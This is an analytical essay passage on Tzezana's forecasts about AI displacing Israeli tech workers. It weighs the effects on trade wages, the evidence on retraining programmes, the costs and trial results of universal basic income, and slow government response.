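Tzezana's 2019 argument and his 2026 forecast are hard to reconcile. In Durden's paraphrase, the jobs that survive are low-paid and unskilled. Weissberg and Shapir report that he sees tech workers moving into trades, but those trades take skill, and a good plumber can earn a decent living. Neither the Haaretz quotations nor the Globes summaries cover what would happen to pay in those trades, so the following analysis is not Tzezana's.

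The programmers themselves would probably take a large pay cut. Maariv's *35,156 שקל לחודש* ("35,156 shekels a month") puts the average Israeli wage at 14,528 shekels a month and reports that high-tech workers earn almost three times as much as everyone else. Someone who goes from 35,000 shekels to the average wage loses nearly 60% of their pay. But most people consider the average wage a middle-class income. If enough programmers took this cut and nothing else changed, the gap between well-paid and ordinary workers would narrow, which is the opposite of polarization.

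However, the newcomers would compete with people already in the trade. Suppose the households of a town spend 1.8 million shekels a month on plumbers' work. With 100 plumbers, each earns 18,000 shekels. If 20 former programmers join them and total spending stays the same, each earns 15,000, a fall of 17%. If lower prices persuade people to renovate bathrooms they had been putting off, spending rises and pay falls less. If people only call a plumber when a pipe bursts, lower prices reduce total spending and pay falls further. The town's former high earners may also put off their own renovations, which would reduce spending too.

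The number of newcomers also matters. About 38,000 Israeli job seekers came from occupations highly exposed to AI, according to The Yeshiva World's *JOB SHAKEUP*. If one in ten chose a trade, the 3,800 newcomers would be a heavy inflow for plumbing alone, but all the trades together could absorb them much more easily. Training would delay their entry, and a beginner can't immediately do the work of a plumber with twenty years' experience. In a trade with a serious shortage, newcomers might shorten waiting lists for years before they lowered pay.

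The forecast therefore fits Tzezana's 2019 argument best if many workers move quickly into trades where demand grows slowly. The owners of AI systems would collect the money firms used to spend on programmers, and pay in the trades would fall. Automation would then reduce plumbers' incomes even if machines had never competed with them for work, while their customers, including poorer ones, would pay less for repairs.

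## What Tzezana says people, schools and governments should do

Tzezana has given workers more detailed advice than he has given schools or governments. Most of that advice comes from his April 2023 column for Hayadan on programmers and ChatGPT. He built the column around a friend he calls L., who managed sixty people at a large technology company. L.'s boss asked him whether ChatGPT could replace the junior programmers. L. tried ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and thought they wrote better code than beginners do. The tools made small mistakes that only a programmer would notice, but L. didn't have to spend hours mentoring them.

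### How to be a "big winner"

Tzezana then told L. about three ways to become what he calls a "big winner" in the future job market. He drew on Tyler Cowen's *Average Is Over* and on *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee.

One way is expertise at the level of a master's degree or doctorate. A graphic artist who knows the theory and the styles can tell an AI what to make and see where the result falls short. Another is motivation and curiosity, along with the ability to learn the basics of new skills. Tzezana imagines a taxi driver who builds a bot to answer customers' calls in his own style, and a 16-year-old who spends a week on an app that would once have taken a team. The last is strategic and critical thinking, which people need in order to know what to ask for and to notice when the AI is wrong.

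L. disagreed about the experts. He thought engineers still used more judgement than the bot, which needed a lot of tinkering, and he guessed that the bot would take about a decade to catch up. Tzezana expected it sooner, and warned that AI would then be able to take the jobs of tech workers who had no unusual skill, motivation or judgement. His 2026 forecast about tech workers extends this warning from three years earlier.

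This is sensible advice for one person, but it can't work for everyone. Tzezana writes that one highly skilled person could replace a whole department. The rest of the department could then lose their jobs even if they had all followed his advice. A programmer who never gets a first job will also find it hard to become an expert, and L. said that his company hired juniors for the simple tasks the bots could now do.

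Tzezana had been blunter in New York in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. CTech's *You can be a super person with AI* (2022) quotes him telling a business audience that people who learned to use AI tools would have superpowers and the rest would fall behind, because "there is no place for mediocrity any longer". He worked for an AI company at the time, so the advice suited his employer, but it was good advice for anyone who took it early. The Israel Innovation Authority's *The Impact of Generative AI on Employment and Occupations* (2025) reports that by November 2025, 95% of respondents to a survey of Israeli high-tech used generative AI every day or every week. Among the daily users, 82% used it for at least three types of task. Now that a programmer's colleagues use AI too, the programmer has to use it better than they do to gain an advantage.

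Tzezana seems to know how demanding his advice is. He ends the column by asking readers to tell him if they work out how to do all this.

### Whether retraining pays

Daphna Aviram-Nitzan, an economist at the Israel Democracy Institute, says that if computers eliminate half of all jobs, many of the people who held them won't be able to move into high-tech. Supermarket cashiers and construction workers will have to retrain, and she wants government and business to pay for it together.

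It is hard to tell whether such courses work by looking at the people who take them, because those who sign up tend to be more motivated, and Tzezana himself says motivated people do better anyway. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which applicants get a place.

*Nine Year Gains* (Anne Roder and Mark Elliott, 2019) reports on one such trial, of Project QUEST, a charity in San Antonio, Texas, that helped adults on low incomes train for health-care jobs such as nursing. It helped with tuition and other costs, and counsellors met the students regularly. About 400 applicants took part, and the researchers compared those who got a place with those who didn't. The QUEST group earned less at first because they were studying, but in the ninth year they earned about $5,000 more than the others.

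Ordinary programmes have done much worse. In the late 1980s the National JTPA Study randomised about 20,000 applicants for government job training at 16 American sites. The training raised adults' earnings by a few hundred dollars a year but did not raise young people's. QUEST prepared people for jobs that local hospitals were trying to fill, which probably explains much of the difference. Israel should probably start by retraining people as nurses and teachers, which it is short of, instead of offering general courses in digital skills.

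Both trials recruited people who had been earning little, so neither shows what would happen to programmers. A programmer gives up more by studying. Someone who turns down a job at 10,000 shekels a month to train for two years loses 240,000 shekels. If the new occupation pays 2,000 shekels a month more than that job, it takes

$$\frac{240{,}000}{2{,}000} = 120$$

months, or ten years, to make up the loss. That may be worthwhile at 35 but is a poor bargain at 58. It also requires savings, or a state that pays people while they learn.

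### Schools and universities

Tzezana puts education first among his main interests in his Live Forever Club profile, but his column on programmers and the reports of his talks contain no specific proposal for schools or universities. The column still has implications for both, because the critical thinking he recommends has to be taught. He also asks whether even a computer science degree still guarantees a good job, but treats the knowledge that comes with an advanced degree as protection.

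Aviram-Nitzan thinks schools should let pupils be wrong sometimes, because children who lose marks for every wrong answer stop taking risks. A teacher could combine her idea with Tzezana's by handing out an essay written by AI and giving marks for finding its errors. Pupils would have to know the subject to find them, so it would be a mistake to teach critical thinking instead of history or chemistry.

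Israeli schools are not close to this yet. Yoav Kisch, the education minister, promotes personalised learning with AI. But according to CTech's *Israel wants to lead in AI education. Its teachers aren't ready yet*, most teachers who use AI use it to prepare lessons and seldom to teach. Many don't feel able to guide pupils on AI, and they regard the ministry as out of touch.

### Universal basic income

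Tzezana takes no position on universal basic income (UBI) in that column or in the reports of his talks. Others often propose it as a solution to the problem he described to Haaretz in 2019, in which companies grow rich while the public can't afford what they sell. An opinion piece in CTech argues for UBI with a thought experiment about aliens who do all of humanity's work. Everyone is unemployed, but there is more of everything, so people can be better off than before as long as something replaces their wages.

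*דבר העורך* ("From the editor"), in the journal of Israel's National Insurance Institute, follows the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs in defining basic income as an income that a political community pays to each of its members individually, without checking their means or requiring them to work. Supporters of the idea have included Thomas Paine in the late eighteenth century and the free-market economist Milton Friedman in 1962.

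The absence of a means test changes what happens when someone finds work. If a cleaner gets a benefit of 3,000 shekels that shrinks by a shekel for every shekel she earns, a job paying 3,000 leaves her no better off. With a UBI she keeps the payment and pays tax on her wages. For someone who receives a payment $G$ and pays for the scheme through an extra tax at rate $t$ on earnings $y$, the net gain is

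$$G - t\,y$$

so people who earn less than $G/t$ come out ahead and people who earn more pay in.

Lia Ettinger and Ofer Sitbon (2016), in *משכורת בסיס לכול* ("A basic salary for all"), ask readers to imagine that every Israeli citizen received 3,000 shekels a month from the country's natural gas and other resources. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics puts the population at just over 10 million. Paying all of them would cost about

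$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 3{,}000 \times 12 = 360 \text{ billion}$$

shekels a year, while the whole state budget for 2025 was about 620 billion. Leaving out children, who are about a third of the population, would reduce the bill to roughly 240 billion. Ettinger and Sitbon put the profits from natural resources at hundreds of billions of shekels. If that is the total over the life of the gas fields, the money would run out within a few years.

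The rest would have to come from taxes. Israel's roughly 4 million salaried jobs, at the average wage of 14,528 shekels a month, pay about 700 billion shekels a year. To raise 360 billion from wages alone, the state would need an extra tax of about 50%. A single person on the average wage would receive 3,000 shekels a month and pay 7,264, while a couple with three children and one average wage would receive 15,000 and pay the same 7,264. The scheme would move a lot of money from single people to large families, whether or not AI had affected either.

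Such a high tax would also discourage work. Someone who already pays 30% on the last shekel earned would keep only 20 agorot of it. If people worked less as a result, there would be less income to tax and the rate would have to rise further. The economist Ofer Setty explains in *Universal basic income: Raise taxes or change progressivity?* (2022) that he and three colleagues built a model of a Western economy to study this. In *Maybe it's impractical, but universal basic income reflects something bigger* (2022), he concludes that "the numbers simply do not add up", though he thinks the idea is popular because workers have good reason to be unhappy.

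The state could lower the tax by cancelling existing benefits, but Israel's full disability pension is more than 3,000 shekels a month, so anyone who had to exchange it for the UBI would be poorer. The state could also tax the owners of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the British minister Jason Stockwood has suggested taxing technology companies to fund a basic income. This fits Tzezana's argument better than a tax on wages, because he fears a future in which wages are a shrinking share of income. Such a tax would be harder for Israel than for the United States, since most of the leading AI companies are American and Israel can't tax most of their profits.

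### What people do with the money

Many people object that a basic income would make recipients stop working. The largest American test so far is OpenResearch's trial, which Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison.

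The people who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,500 a year lower, an eighth of the $12,000 a year they received, so very few of them had given up work. But the money didn't help them find better jobs, and the researchers found no clear increase in education or training overall, although younger recipients may have studied more. These results give little support to the hope that displaced workers will use a basic income to retrain. In a companion paper on health, recipients felt less stressed in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second.

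The trial can't show how a national scheme would work. Its recipients knew that the payments would stop after three years, which is a good reason to keep a job, and nobody raised their taxes to pay for it. In *Basic Income in Israel*, the Kohelet Policy Forum, an Israeli think tank that favours small government, makes the related complaint that no country has fully introduced a basic income and that field experiments usually focus on the unemployed instead of a representative sample. A highly paid programmer, who would be paying for the scheme, might respond quite differently from someone who gained by it.

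### Governments that wait

In 2016 Tzezana told Evyatar that he feared policymakers would act only once things became difficult. He worried even more that governments would be too inflexible to balance public demands against responsible decisions. For example, taxi drivers who lose their income to driverless cars may demand a ban. A ban would protect them for a while but leave every passenger worse off. Paying them to retrain would cost the state money and might not satisfy them.

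He returned to the problem in September 2020, in a talk about the climate and Covid-19. Manela (2020), in *Scaring people about Covid-19 or climate change will not do the trick*, quotes him as saying that average people don't care about the earth. "They care about feeding their children, about having a job", he said, and about a sense of purpose. He concluded that a policy has to protect people's livelihoods to win their support. The same reasoning would count against a retraining scheme that left families without an income for two years, though he wasn't discussing automation.

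Tzezana warned Israel's parliament about changes in employment in 2016. On 2 February that year, its State Control Committee met to consider asking the state comptroller for an opinion on how well the country was preparing for them, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 82* (2016) ("Protocol no. 82"). Seven years later, the Knesset's research division called all attempts to regulate AI amateurish at best, according to a summary in Hayadan's *The employment crisis*. In May 2024, a subcommittee on AI met to discuss its effect on employment, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 3* (2024) ("Protocol no. 3"). Meetings are weak evidence of what a government has done, but members were still discussing the subject eight years after Tzezana's warning.

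The state has been keener to promote AI than to prepare workers for it. Ziv Katzir told Israel Hayom (2024) that Israel needed its national AI program to stay at the forefront of technology. Voters aren't pressing for a different approach. In *סקר Risks That Matter* ("Risks That Matter survey"), Aviram-Nitzan and Eitan Ben-Eliya (2026) found that Israelis were less afraid of losing their jobs to robots than people in most of the countries surveyed. Israelis were also more likely than the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to expect technology to improve their own work within five years.

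Gil Epstein, who co-wrote the Taub Center's study of AI and unemployment, has proposed a way to act sooner. In *מדיניות בנוגע להשפעת הבינה המלאכותית על התעסוקה* ("Policy on AI's effect on employment"), published on a Tel Aviv University site, he sets out four scenarios for programmers, based on how quickly AI improves and how quickly organisations adopt it. He recommends some measures now, such as training people to work with AI and changing what students learn, and wants early-warning indicators to trigger larger ones. A government that agreed on the triggers in advance would find it harder to wait. But it would have to choose them carefully, because unemployment figures miss programmers who have moved to worse-paid work.

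### Pessimist now, optimist later

Zvi Shiller, the head of the Israeli Robotics Association, was more optimistic in the 2016 debate. He told the committee that Israel could become a global centre for robotics and create more jobs than it lost. But a robotics industry may employ many engineers without hiring any former cashiers. Noah Efron of Bar-Ilan University told Evyatar that Israel also had to think about good jobs for people outside high-tech. He wanted a broad democratic debate about which technologies to adopt and how to treat the people whose way of life they end.

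Tzezana told Evyatar, "In the short term I am a pessimist ..." He said humanity had faced similar challenges over the past two centuries and had come out better off.

People were better off after industrialisation, but machines were only part of the reason. Governments also introduced compulsory schooling, limits on working hours and state pensions, often decades after the need for them was obvious. If long-term improvement depends on governments doing something similar again, Tzezana's doubts about them are also a reason to be less confident about the long term.
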